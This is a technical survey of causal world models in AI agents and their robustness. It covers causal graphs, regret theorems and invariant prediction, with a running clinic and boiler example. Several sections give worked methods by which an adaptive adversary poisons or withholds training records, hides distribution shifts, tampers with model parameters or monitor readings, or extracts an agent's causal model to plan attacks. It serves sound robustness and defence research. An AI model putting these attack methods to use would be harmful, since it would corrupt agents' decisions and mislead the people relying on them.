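# Causal world models in AI agents and their resistance to adaptive adversaries

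## Causal models, agents and adversaries

A causal world model is an AI agent's model of its environment that predicts what will happen when somebody changes part of that environment from outside. An agent is any program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. It can use a causal world model to predict the result of an action before taking it, and reject the action if that result is bad. The subject combines causal inference, which studies when data can reveal causes and effects, with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards.

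Correlations often mislead anyone who acts on them, and a causal model should mislead less. But an agent has to learn that model from data, using assumptions that the data cannot fully test. An adversary can tamper with the data or create a situation in which the assumptions are false. How much the causal model still helps depends on what the adversary can access and how much they know about the agent.

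### Seeing and doing

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses three variables to describe a clinic that offers two treatments for a chronic disease. Age (U) is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 1 (X = 1) to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 (X = 0) to older patients. Patients recover (Y = 1) if their age is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below 0.4 − Δ under treatment 1, where Δ is between 0 and 0.4. If Δ is 0.2, treatment 0 is better because it cures everyone treatment 1 cures, as well as patients between 0.2 and 0.4.

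An agent that takes over the clinic finds the records of 1,000 patients, without their ages. About 200 received treatment 0, and none of them recovered. Of the 800 who received treatment 1, about 200 recovered. So P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0 and P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.25, and the agent concludes that treatment 1 works better. But if it gave all 1,000 patients treatment 0, 400 would recover, compared with 200 if it gave them all treatment 1. The notation do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x from outside, whatever would otherwise have determined it. To choose a treatment, the agent needs P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.4 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.2, which rank the treatments in the opposite order from the probabilities it calculated from the records.

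The problem comes from age, a hidden common cause (often called an "unobserved confounder"), which is an unrecorded variable that affects two recorded ones and makes them correlate. A causal graph of the clinic has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, so with age as U, the arrows are U → X, U → Y and X → Y. If age is missing from the records, researchers usually drop U and draw a two-headed arrow between X and Y. Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value from its direct causes and chance. The graph contains much less information than the mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a clinic in which the sign of Δ is flipped, so that treatment 1 is the better one, has exactly the same graph.

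What the graph does provide is a way to take the system apart. The joint probability splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(U, X, Y) = P(U) · P(X | U) · P(Y | X, U)

An intervention replaces one factor and leaves the others unchanged. Under do(X = 0), the doctors' rule, P(X | U), drops out, X is 0 for everybody, and the biology in the last factor stays the same. In *Causal Structure Learning*, a review of methods for finding graphs, Squires and Uhler (2022) distinguish interventions by how much they change. A soft intervention can alter a mechanism in any way, for instance by moving the doctors' age limit to 0.6. A hard intervention removes the influence of the variable's causes but may leave it random, as when a coin toss assigns the treatments. A do-intervention sets the variable to a fixed value. An agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, is also an intervention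 because it replaces the doctors' rule.

According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026), seeing an action and doing it lead to the same prediction when the agent conditions on its own action and the full state of the environment, and nothing unobserved affects both action and outcome. An ordinary predictor trained on logs can then learn the right answer without causal machinery, given enough data on the relevant actions and states. The clinic's records would lack that data even if they included age, because they contain no patient under 0.8 who received treatment 0, and more records of the same kind would not help.

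### Which graph is it?

In the clinic the graph was known. Usually an agent must find it, and observational data (records made without interfering) rarely settle the matter.

In the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, A and C are correlated, but not among cases with the same value of B. The graphs imply no other independence, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them unless the learner assumes something about the form of the mechanisms. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. In the graph A → B ← C, however, A and C are independent but become dependent once B is known, just as whether it rained and whether a sprinkler ran can become dependent once we know the lawn is wet. Squires and Uhler explain that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, in which two unconnected variables both cause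 a third.

Interventional data, the records of what followed interventions, can distinguish among the equivalent graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. If the agent changes A and both B and C respond, the first graph is correct. If they do not, the other two remain possible. Changing B is the better experiment because it distinguishes all three graphs at once: only C responds in the first, only A in the second, and both in the third. The number of experiments can matter less than their targets. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) gives an example in which experiments on one variable, and on the other two jointly, still leave two of three equivalent graphs possible. An agent can also run the experiments itself. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025), the learner intervenes in its environment repeatedly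 while it builds its world model.

These methods infer the causal graph from statistical independences, so they must assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph makes them so. Without this assumption, an absent correlation would not show that an arrow is missing, and a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables would fit any data. Faithfulness can fail when one variable affects another along two paths whose effects cancel. Squires and Uhler note that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the effects are random. However, near-cancellation can look like independence in a small sample, and an adversary who can tune the strengths can make the effects cancel deliberately. Hidden common causes further increase the number of possible graphs, since any correlation between two recorded variables might come from an unrecorded third.

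### From a model to an action

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), the term "world model" is applied to predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that output predictions and actions together. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In this report, a world model counts as causal only if it predicts the results of interventions.

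Madapathi's planner shows how an agent can use one. The motivating case is a coding agent that writes a database migration, which runs without error and silently deletes a constraint on which other services depend. The harm comes a step or two after the action. The planner therefore works as follows:

1. It takes each candidate action as a do-intervention and simulates the next few steps, with no further action after the first.
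2. It discards every candidate whose simulated future breaks a safety condition at any step.
3. From the rest it picks the one with the best predicted result for the goal.
4. If no candidate is left, it defers and does nothing.

The model inside this planner has one small neural network per variable, and each network receives only that variable's direct causes as input. An action replaces the mechanism of the variable it sets and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The agent can therefore predict the effect of two simultaneous changes from mechanisms it learned separately, even if it never saw the two changes together. Madapathi tested this in simulated environments of ten variables, scoring safety violations on a scale from 0, for a planner that simulates the true environment, to 1, for a planner that predicts no change. On unseen two-variable actions, the causal model scored 0.18 and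 the best model without causal structure scored 0.28. But the same design did worse than its rivals when it had to learn its own variables instead of using the observed ones, because setting a learned variable did not correspond to the agent's actual action.

A causal world model is explicit if it contains a causal graph that a person can inspect. Many agents have no such graph. A policy trained directly on rewards, or a language model trained on text full of actions and their consequences, may still hold causal knowledge, but an observer can only infer it from behaviour. Such a model is implicit. The term here also covers a neural network that predicts the next state from state and action without a graph, although Richens and colleagues call any separate predictive model explicit. Implicit models deserve attention because *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024)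 proves that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. For security, an explicit graph has the advantage that a defender can audit it, but an adversary can also target a particular arrow in it.

A world model can cause harm even if the agent isn't using it when it acts. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planning with a model from learning in imagination, where the agent trains its policy on experience simulated by the model. A policy trained this way can retain the model's errors even if it never uses the model again.

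### What an adversary can reach

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Some attackers want to disable a system or extract private data. The concern here is what NIST calls an integrity violation, in which the system keeps running but its outputs serve the adversary. An adversary can attempt this at five places in an agent with a causal world model.

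| Point of attack | What the adversary changes | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Data that the agent learns from without having acted | Someone edits or deletes patient files |
| Experiments | The agent's own interventions, or the results it gets back | Someone swaps the pills in the agent's trial |
| Assumptions about hidden causes | Unrecorded influences that the agent takes to be absent or weak | Someone steers frail patients towards one treatment and leaves no trace |
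| Reacting environment | The behaviour of people or systems that respond to the policy | Patients learn the agent's rule and misstate their symptoms |
| Trained model | The finished model's parameters, or its inputs in use | Someone alters the model file or a monitor's readings |

Poisoning here means interfering with data by altering, adding or withholding it. NIST's definition of data poisoning mentions only inserting and modifying samples, but withholding them can do just as much damage. In an example from Squires and Uhler, a laboratory keeps only the families of mice whose youngest member weighs over 20 grams. The remaining records are all true, but the correlations among them can still be wrong.

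Adversaries also differ in how much they may change. For a fixed set of records, the natural limit is the corrupted fraction ε, the share of records the adversary controls. When the agent learns over many rounds, the limit is more often a corruption budget C, the total change the adversary may make across all rounds. Adversaries' knowledge also varies, ranging from full access to the model, the planner and any defence to only being able to submit queries and observe the answers.

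An adaptive adversary can do more damage than random error, even when both corrupt the same number of records. Suppose the clinic's agent runs a trial that randomly assigns 500 patients to each treatment. About 200 recover on treatment 0 and 100 on treatment 1. If a careless clerk enters the wrong outcome for 102 patients at random, the recovery rates become roughly 0.42 and 0.26. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, but treatment 0 still leads, and a larger trial with the same error rate would make its lead clearer. An adversary who controls the same number of entries can reverse the result by marking 51 recovered patients on treatment 0 as uncured and 51 uncured patients on treatment 1 as recovered. Treatment 1 then appears better, with 151 recoveries to 149.

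That attack was fixed in advance. An adaptive adversary knows or observes the agent's method and responds to it. Suppose the agent looks at the first 100 patients and then gives everyone else whichever treatment leads. The expected count is 20 recoveries against 10, and six false entries for each treatment change it to 14 against 16. By falsifying 12 records, 1.2 per cent of the total, the adversary determines which treatment the other 900 patients receive.

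A defence that withstands accidental errors may fail against an adversary, and one that withstands a planned attack may fail against an attacker who has studied it. Wang and colleagues hold that testing a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence or can try again. Many published tests of world models use only fixed perturbations or plain noise, so their results don't establish robustness to such an attacker.

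### Measuring the damage

The most direct way to measure an attack's damage to an explicit causal model is to count the wrong edges in its graph. Edges can be missing, spurious or reversed, and many studies report the total as the structural Hamming distance. Markov equivalence leaves the direction of some edges undetermined even with clean data, so the relevant figure is the increase in this distance that the attack causes.

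The count misses errors that are not in the arrows, though. In Madapathi's ten-variable environments, the causal model recovered the true graph without error in all 15 runs, but its planner still scored 0.25 on the violation scale for single-variable actions. Supplying the true graph from the start lowered the score only to 0.24. The count can also include wrong arrows that change no decision. Wang and colleagues therefore propose asking whether an error is "decision critical", meaning that it alters a safety-relevant relation, such as which plan is feasible or which ranks first. The adversary's errors in the trial were decision critical, but the clerk's were not, even though they changed every estimate.

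Measures of reward are closer to what people care about. An agent's return is the total reward it collects, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The loss of return is the agent's return without the attack minus its return under attack. This is easy to measure because it requires only two runs of the same agent, but it can make a bad agent look robust, since its return is low even without the attack.

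Regret avoids that by comparing the agent with the best available policy instead of with its own earlier performance. Richens and Everitt define it as the drop in expected utility relative to an optimal policy. The agent that trusts the clinic's records and prescribes treatment 1 has a regret of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 recoveries per patient, or 200 over 1,000 patients, even without an adversary.

The standard formula for regret can mislead when an adversary reacts to the agent. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) contrasts an oblivious adversary, whose penalty in each round depends only on the agent's current action, with an adaptive one, whose penalty may also depend on the agent's earlier actions. The standard formula replaces the agent's action in each round with a better one but keeps the history that the agent actually produced. Suppose some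 action always provokes the adversary into making every option equally bad in the next round. An agent that repeats this action forever loses nearly everything, yet it has almost no regret by the standard formula, because no other action would have done better in any given round. The paper instead proposes policy regret, which compares the agent's total loss with the loss it would have suffered if it had followed another course from the start and the adversary had reacted to that course. If patients lie to get round the agent's rule, the fair comparison is with a different rule and the lies that rule would have provoked.

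## What a causal model guarantees when the environment changes

An agent that knows the mechanisms of its environment can often predict the effects of a change before it has any new data. Richens and Everitt prove three related theorems. The first two show how to reconstruct a causal model from the choices of an agent that copes with a large set of changes. The third shows that an agent with a causal model can use it to choose well after a change. Only the third provides a guarantee for someone building an agent, and an adversary can break its conditions.

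### What the theorems assume

The agent observes some variables, makes a single decision and receives a utility that depends on its action and the environment. An analyst watches what the agent chooses. The analyst knows the utility function and the list of variables, but not the causal graph or the mechanisms.

The changes are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 5 to it. In a mixture of interventions, chance decides which of several takes place. The agent's regret has to stay below a bound δ under every mixture of interventions on any variable in the environment, including variables the agent cannot observe. The agent learns which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor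 knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the ward to see its effects.

The first two theorems need two more assumptions. The first is that the decision does not affect the environment variables on which the utility depends, just as labelling an image does not change the image. The second is that no single action is best in every state of the environment. The clinic violates the second assumption, because treatment 0 cures everyone whom treatment 1 cures, at any age. An agent that always prescribes treatment 0 has no regret however the patients' ages shift, even if it has no causal knowledge. Robustness to a few kinds of change is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a causal model.

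### Reading a graph from an agent's choices

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) illustrates the reconstruction with a small example. An agent guesses whether a variable A is 0 or 1 and earns a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Another variable, B, may affect A. The analyst wants to know P(A = 0 | do(B = 0)) but sees only the guesses.

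1. The analyst announces do(B = 0), and the agent guesses 0. This reveals only that 0 is the likelier value.
2. The analyst finds an intervention that reverses the best guess. Here do(A = 1) will serve.
3. The analyst announces a mixture: do(B = 0) with probability q, and do(A = 1) otherwise. A is now 0 with probability q · P(A = 0 | do(B = 0)).
4. The analyst varies q and notes where the guess switches. Both guesses are equally good at that point, so the probability in step 3 must be one half. The switch comes at q = 5/7, which gives P(A = 0 | do(B = 0)) = 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7.

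The same steps for do(B = 1) give a probability of 0.1. Changing B changes A, so the graph has an arrow B → A. In a larger graph, the analyst holds all other variables fixed to make sure that the effect is direct. The analyst starts with the variables that enter the utility and works backwards to their causes, then to the causes of those.

Richens and Everitt prove in their first theorem that, if the agent is optimal, this method recovers the exact graph and every mechanism upstream of the utility in almost all environments. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of the outcomes, not their average, never affects the best action, so nothing about it can be inferred from the agent's choices. As with faithfulness, "almost all" is less reassuring when an adversary sets the parameters, because the adversary might choose one of the exceptions.

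The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a causal model, but not that the agent consults such a model when it chooses. Richens and Everitt see extracting the model as a way to inspect opaque systems, but an adversary could also extract a copy and plan attacks against it. To do this, the adversary would have to test the agent under interventions on every relevant variable, which takes far more than ordinary query access.

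### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Suppose the guessing agent's regret can be as high as 0.1. The agent can then switch its guess anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, and the analyst's estimate of the true value of 0.7 can range from 0.64 to 0.78. The estimate of the true value of 0.1 can range from 0 to 0.18. These ranges don't overlap, so the analyst can be sure of the arrow B → A. If the true values had been 0.70 and 0.65, the analyst could not have distinguished the effect of B from the agent's errors.

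The second theorem generalises this. For small δ, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ. The reconstructed graph contains no false arrows, but it may omit arrows whose effects are about as small as δ.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a choice between two actions and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever both actions satisfied the regret bound. When the bound was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, the method still found the correct graph in about 90 per cent of the environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to audit an agent, but the task was about as easy as causal discovery gets, since only the direction of one arrow was unknown.

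### Why the converse is weaker

The result that robust agents must have causal models does not imply that agents with causal models are robust. The third theorem proves this converse under three conditions: the model includes all common causes, each probability in it is nearly correct, and the agent knows which change has occurred. The agent can then find a policy whose regret grows at most in proportion to the model's error, for small errors.

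Whether the agent knows about the change matters less in the first two theorems. An agent that copes with unannounced changes would also cope with announced ones, since it could ignore the announcement, so it too must have a causal model. But a causal model that the agent can use to respond to a known change may be useless if the agent does not know that anything has changed. An adversary can therefore attack the guarantee by corrupting the model or by hiding the change.

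### From model error to regret

Suppose an agent chooses in each round between action a, which succeeds with probability 0.52, and action b, which succeeds with probability 0.48. An adversary can shift each of the agent's estimates by up to 0.03. It lowers the estimate for a to 0.49 and raises the estimate for b to 0.51. The agent now picks b and loses, on average, 0.04 successes a round, or 40 over 1,000 rounds.

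In general, let p(a) and p(b) be the true probabilities and let p̂(a) and p̂(b) be the estimates, each wrong by at most η. If a is the best action but the agent picks b, then p̂(b) must be at least as large as p̂(a). So

p(a) − p(b) = [p(a) − p̂(a)] + [p̂(a) − p̂(b)] + [p̂(b) − p(b)] ≤ η + 0 + η = 2η

The agent loses at most 2η a round, however many actions it has, because only its estimates for the best action and the chosen one affect the bound. With η = 0.03, the limit is 0.06. The adversary comes closest to this limit when the true gap between the two actions is just under 0.06. If the gap is larger, the agent still chooses the better action and the attack has no effect. The loss need not shrink over time, so an adversary that can keep the estimates wrong for T rounds can cause a total loss of up to 2ηT.

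This limit keeps losses small when η is small, but η here is the error in the value of an action. An adversary who tampers with a causal model corrupts its mechanisms, and the agent combines many of those to compute one value. If the model has k binary variables, each probability in their mechanisms is wrong by at most η, and utility runs from 0 to 1, the errors can add up. The value of an action may then be wrong by as much as kη, which raises the limit on regret to 2kη. For ten variables and η = 0.03, the limit is 0.6, which guarantees little when regret can't exceed 1.

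Small errors in an agent's model can do more harm when they concern rare observations. Suppose that, of every 1,000 patients, six have both a certain symptom and a disease, and four have the symptom without the disease. Treatment helps only the first group, and only the second group does well without it. An adversary that shifts just 0.002 of the probability in the agent's model can swap these two numbers. The agent then stops treating patients with the symptom, and its success rate among them falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Averaged over all patients, the loss is only 0.002, because the symptom is rare. But if the adversary can also ensure that every patient the agent sees has the symptom, the loss becomes 0.2 per patient. Choosing which patients the agent sees is a form of selection bias, which Richens and Everitt exclude from the changes their theorems cover.

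### When nobody announces the change

Hiding a change can do more damage than corrupting the model. For example, the guessing agent from earlier could have a perfect model (η = 0) but be unable to observe B. If it assumes that B is 0 when the adversary has set it to 1, it guesses 0 and is right 10 per cent of the time. The other guess would have been right 90 per cent of the time, so the agent's regret is 0.8.

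The agent could hedge by guessing 1 with probability 2/3, which makes its regret about 0.27 whichever value the adversary chose. No agent without information about B can guarantee a lower regret, so part of the loss comes from not knowing about the change, and improving the causal model will not remove that part.

The obvious remedy is to have the agent estimate which change has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents changes as interventions on a causal model and has the agent maintain a joint belief about the current state and the kind of environment it is in. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of sequential decisions by an agent that sees only part of the state.) If the guessing agent gives probability b to B = 1, guessing 0 succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.6b and guessing 1 with probability 0.3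 + 0.6b, so it should switch to guessing 1 once b exceeds one third. Plotted against b, the value of the best guess follows the higher of two straight lines. The paper proves that the value function keeps this piecewise-linear, convex shape over any finite number of steps under an unknown change, so existing planning methods still apply. However, the belief can only cover changes that the designer thought to include, and an adversary will look for one that is missing.

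An agent needs memory to form such a belief. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive no label for their environment and must rely only on their own history. Suppose two environments lead the agent to the same state, but one requires it to turn left there and the other right. The paper proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive with a different probability distribution over its memories in each. The closer the agent is to optimal, the less these distributions can overlap.

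An adversary could therefore aim to make the agent's history look the same in both environments up to the turn. If it succeeds, the agent cannot tell the environments apart, however much it remembers, and must do badly in at least one. Yamin and colleagues also assume that the hidden environment stays fixed throughout an episode, so their theorem does not cover an adversary that switches it halfway, after the agent has decided which one it is in.

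### Agents that act on their environment

Unlike systems that only label things, most agents affect the outcomes they are rewarded for. A sprinkler controller rewarded for wet grass, for example, can water the grass. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that such an agent, too, must have learned the causal model of its environment if it adapts to a large enough set of changes.

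The method in their earlier workshop paper needs stronger assumptions to achieve this. The agent must be exactly optimal after every mixture of interventions, and the analyst must already know which variables surround the decision and how the action affects the variables it influences directly. The workshop paper leaves nearly optimal agents to future research. The work the method requires also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 20 binary variables already have more than a million combinations of values. This should slow down both auditors and adversaries who want to extract the model.

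When several agents share an environment, an analyst who can freely query one robust agent may be able to recover the whole causal model and use it to compute optimal policies for the others. The method treats the other agents' policies as fixed while the analyst recovers the model, so it does not describe an opponent who changes its policy in response.

A causal model learned at one time can also be wrong at another. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a farm where irrigation makes no difference to the soil in the rainy season, because rain has already soaked it. A causal graph based on two consecutive rainy days would have no arrow from irrigation to soil moisture, which would be wrong in the dry season. An adversary who controls when the agent learns and when it acts could exploit this.

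### What general competence reveals

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens and colleagues, studies an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment, rather than one goal in many environments. The agent sees the full state. The analyst gives it a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent might take an action 100 times and aim to get a certain result either at most k times or more than k times. As k rises, the agent switches from the second goal to the first. If it switches near k = 30, the result has a probability of about 0.3 each time the agent takes the action.

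For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is now the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. Take δ = 0 and n = 101. The bound is 0.07 for a transition with a probability of 0.5, but 0.014 for one with a probability of 0.01. In the second case the permitted error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's competence is compatible with a model in which the transition never happens. An adversary who can trigger rare events would start there. And if the agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, the authors prove that even optimal behaviour places no useful bound on its world model.

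*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this work with selection theorems, which show what internal structure an agent must have if it performs well enough on a given family of tasks. The theorems allow agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, and require low regret only on average over the tasks. This is more realistic, but an agent with an average regret of 1 per cent over 1,000 tasks may fail completely on ten of them, and an adversary would choose those ten.

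One of Nayebi's lemmas also shows that good performance is weak evidence that an agent gets close decisions right. Regret, as a share of the best achievable success rate, equals the probability of choosing the wrong action times the difference between the two actions' success rates, divided by the better action's success rate. For the actions that succeed with probability 0.52 and 0.48, an agent that always chooses wrongly has a regret of 0.04 ÷ 0.52, or 7.7 per cent, so it would pass a test that allows 10 per cent. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, an agent could pass the same test only if it chose wrongly no more than about 11 per cent of the time.

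Nayebi points out that even a perfect record of transitions need not determine the causal relations between variables within the same state. Suppose a boiler's pressure and its alarm always change together in the same time step. A model can correctly predict both after any action the agent takes, without representing whether the pressure sets off the alarm or the alarm controls the pressure. The difference matters once an adversary does something outside the agent's set of actions, such as cutting the wire to the alarm.

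Such a model also does not determine counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in the same case under another action. In the clinic, the recovery rate is 0.4 under treatment 0 and 0.2 under treatment 1. With these rates, treatment 0 could cure everyone treatment 1 cures, or the two could cure entirely different people. An investigator therefore needs assumptions beyond the agent's predictions to determine whether a particular patient would have recovered without an adversary's interference.

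None of these theorems requires the agent to store a graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) measured whether having one helps. When the models could observe everything and trained on matched data, a model with a causal graph and one without had the same error outside the training conditions. When the models could observe only part of the environment, the correct graph limited the spread of errors. It also helped when the layout of the environment changed, but made no difference when only the agents' policies changed. None of these shifts was chosen by an adversary who knew the graph, but the results suggest that a graph is most useful when information is missing, which is also when an agent finds it hardest to tell what has changed. Such an agent may do better relying on predictors that have stayed accurate across several environments.

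## Learning from what stays constant across environments

A predictor that stays accurate in several environments may be accurate because it uses the target's causes. In this line of research, an environment is one set of conditions under which data was collected, such as a hospital, a year or an experiment. An intervention on other variables leaves the target's mechanism unchanged, so the target keeps the same relation to its direct causes, while its relation to everything else may change. An agent can therefore look for the causes by searching for predictors that have the same relation to the target in every environment. It does not need to know the causal graph. Unlike the agents in the theorems above, it also does not need to know what has changed, as long as the target's own mechanism has not.

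### Which predictor withstands which attack

Suppose an agent monitors a boiler. X1 is the fuel flow, Y is the pressure and X2 is the reading of a pressure gauge, all as deviations from their normal levels:

Y = X1 + N₁
X2 = Y + N₂

X1 and the noise terms N₁ and N₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent has to estimate Y from X1 and X2.

A predictor that uses X1 alone is wrong by N₁, so its mean squared error is 1. One that uses the average (X1 + X2)/2 is wrong by (N₁ − N₂)/2, so its mean squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. No other predictor beats the average in undisturbed data, even though the gauge reading is an effect of the pressure and not a cause.

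Now let an adversary add s to the gauge reading. The average is then wrong by (N₁ − N₂ − s)/2, and its error rises to 1/2 + s²/4. The causal predictor, X1, still has an error of 1. It wins only if s² is greater than 2, which means that the adversary must move the gauge by more than about 1.4 standard deviations of its noise. The other cases follow in the same way:

| What the adversary does | Error of X1 | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 |
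|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1/2 |
| Changes the actual fuel flow | 1 | 1/2 |
| Adds s to the gauge reading | 1 | 1/2 + s²/4 |
| Blocks a valve, which raises the pressure by t | 1 + t² | 1/2 + t²/4 |
| Adds r to the agent's reading of the fuel flow | 1 + r² | 1/2 + r²/4 |

Blocking the valve changes the mechanism that determines Y. The causal predictor's estimate stays the same because the fuel flow hasn't changed. The gauge still responds to the true pressure, so using it halves the error, and the causal predictor does worse for every value of t. It also does worse if the adversary falsifies the fuel reading, because the agent then applies the correct relation between fuel and pressure to a wrong number. Relying on causes protects the agent against tampering with effects but makes it more vulnerable to tampering with the target or with the measurement of the causes.

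But the agent cannot use the average in place of the causal predictor when choosing an action. Before it adds fuel, it has no gauge reading of the result. And if the agent forced the gauge to read 4 units lower, the average would fall by 2 while the pressure stayed the same.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the constancy of causal relations into a statistical procedure:

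1. List every set of candidate variables, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the target's distribution, given the variables in the set, is the same in all environments.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

Suppose the agent has boiler records from two environments, and in the second the operator fed in 3 more units of fuel. The empty set fails because the pressure rose. The gauge alone also fails, because the best estimate of the pressure from X2 is (2/3)X2 in the first environment and 1 + (2/3)X2 in the second. The set {X1} passes. So does {X1, X2}, because nobody disturbed the pressure's mechanism or the gauge's. Only X1 is in both passing sets, so the procedure correctly reports X1.

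The guarantee has a short proof. If no environment disturbs the target's mechanism, the set of its direct causes satisfies the condition in step 2, and a test with error rate α accepts that set with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever the test accepts it, everything the procedure reports must belong to that set. The chance of reporting any false cause is therefore at most α, however few environments there are. The proof does not assume faithfulness, so an adversary cannot break the guarantee merely by making two causal paths cancel.

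The drawback is that the procedure often reports nothing. It reports only variables that belong to every passing set, so if all the environments are alike, the empty set passes and there is nothing to report. In 100 simulated settings run by Peters and colleagues, the procedure kept the rate of false reports below the chosen limit of 5 per cent, while every rival method reached 40 per cent or more in some settings. But it was the best at finding exactly the right causes in only 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was the best in 54.

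### Shifts of limited size

The causal predictor is the best choice if the adversary can move the gauge by any amount. Most adversaries face some limit, such as the point at which an operator would notice. Let the agent put weight w on the gauge and 1 − w on the fuel flow. Its error is then

(1 − w)² + w² + w²s²

If s² can be at most S, the worst-case error is smallest when w = 1/(2 + S), where it equals (1 + S)/(2 + S). This is always below the causal predictor's error of 1. With S = 8, for example, the agent should give the gauge a weight of 0.1, and its error is then 0.82 without an attack and 0.9 under the worst permitted one. Even if the agent has underestimated the adversary, it still does better than the causal predictor as long as s² is below 2S + 2, which is 18 here.

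Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a general method for this kind of compromise. An anchor is a recorded variable, such as the site or the batch, that shifts other variables but that none of them affects. The method splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor explains linearly and a remainder, and minimises

E[(remainder)²] + γ · E[(part explained by the anchor)²]

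(This γ is not the discount factor for rewards.) For linear systems, they prove that this sum equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions the anchor moved the training data, with squares up to γ times as large. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression. If the anchor affects the target only through the predictors, the solution approaches the causal predictor as γ grows. Suppose the boiler's gauge read 1 unit too high in half of the records and 1 unit too low in the other half. The anchor then explains an error of size w, the penalty is γw², and γ has the same role as S.

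The direction of a shift matters at least as much as its size. If the adversary blocks the valve instead, with t² at most 8, the best weight on the gauge is 0.9 rather than 0.1. An agent prepared for only one of these attacks has an error of 7.3 under the worst case of the other. An adaptive adversary will find out which attack the agent expects and use the other. If either attack is possible, but not both at once, the plain average gives the best guarantee, with a worst-case error of 2.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which a shift affects a hidden common cause, and a predictor that used the true causal effect did worse than ordinary regression however large the shift was.

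### Invariant risk minimization

Both methods start from a list of meaningful variables. A camera supplies pixels, and no pixel is a cause of anything that interests the agent. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore proposed to learn the variables as well. A function Φ turns the raw input into features, and a simple predictor w turns the features into an answer. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

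minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must be the best predictor on top of Φ in every environment e

This is hard to compute because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. In practice, researchers fix w at the number 1 and add a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ] over Φ

The first term rewards accuracy. The gradient in the second term measures whether scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. If it would, the features relate differently to the target there than in other environments, and the term penalizes the predictor. The number λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

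The best-known demonstration used images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label in 80 per cent of cases in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour, and its accuracy fell from 87 per cent in training to 17 per cent in the test. A model trained with invariant risk minimization scored 71 per cent in training and 67 per cent in the test, close to the 73 per cent test accuracy of a model without access to colour. A later paper, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), made colour the stable feature and the digit the unstable one in some of its experiments. The practical version of the method failed most clearly in those cases.

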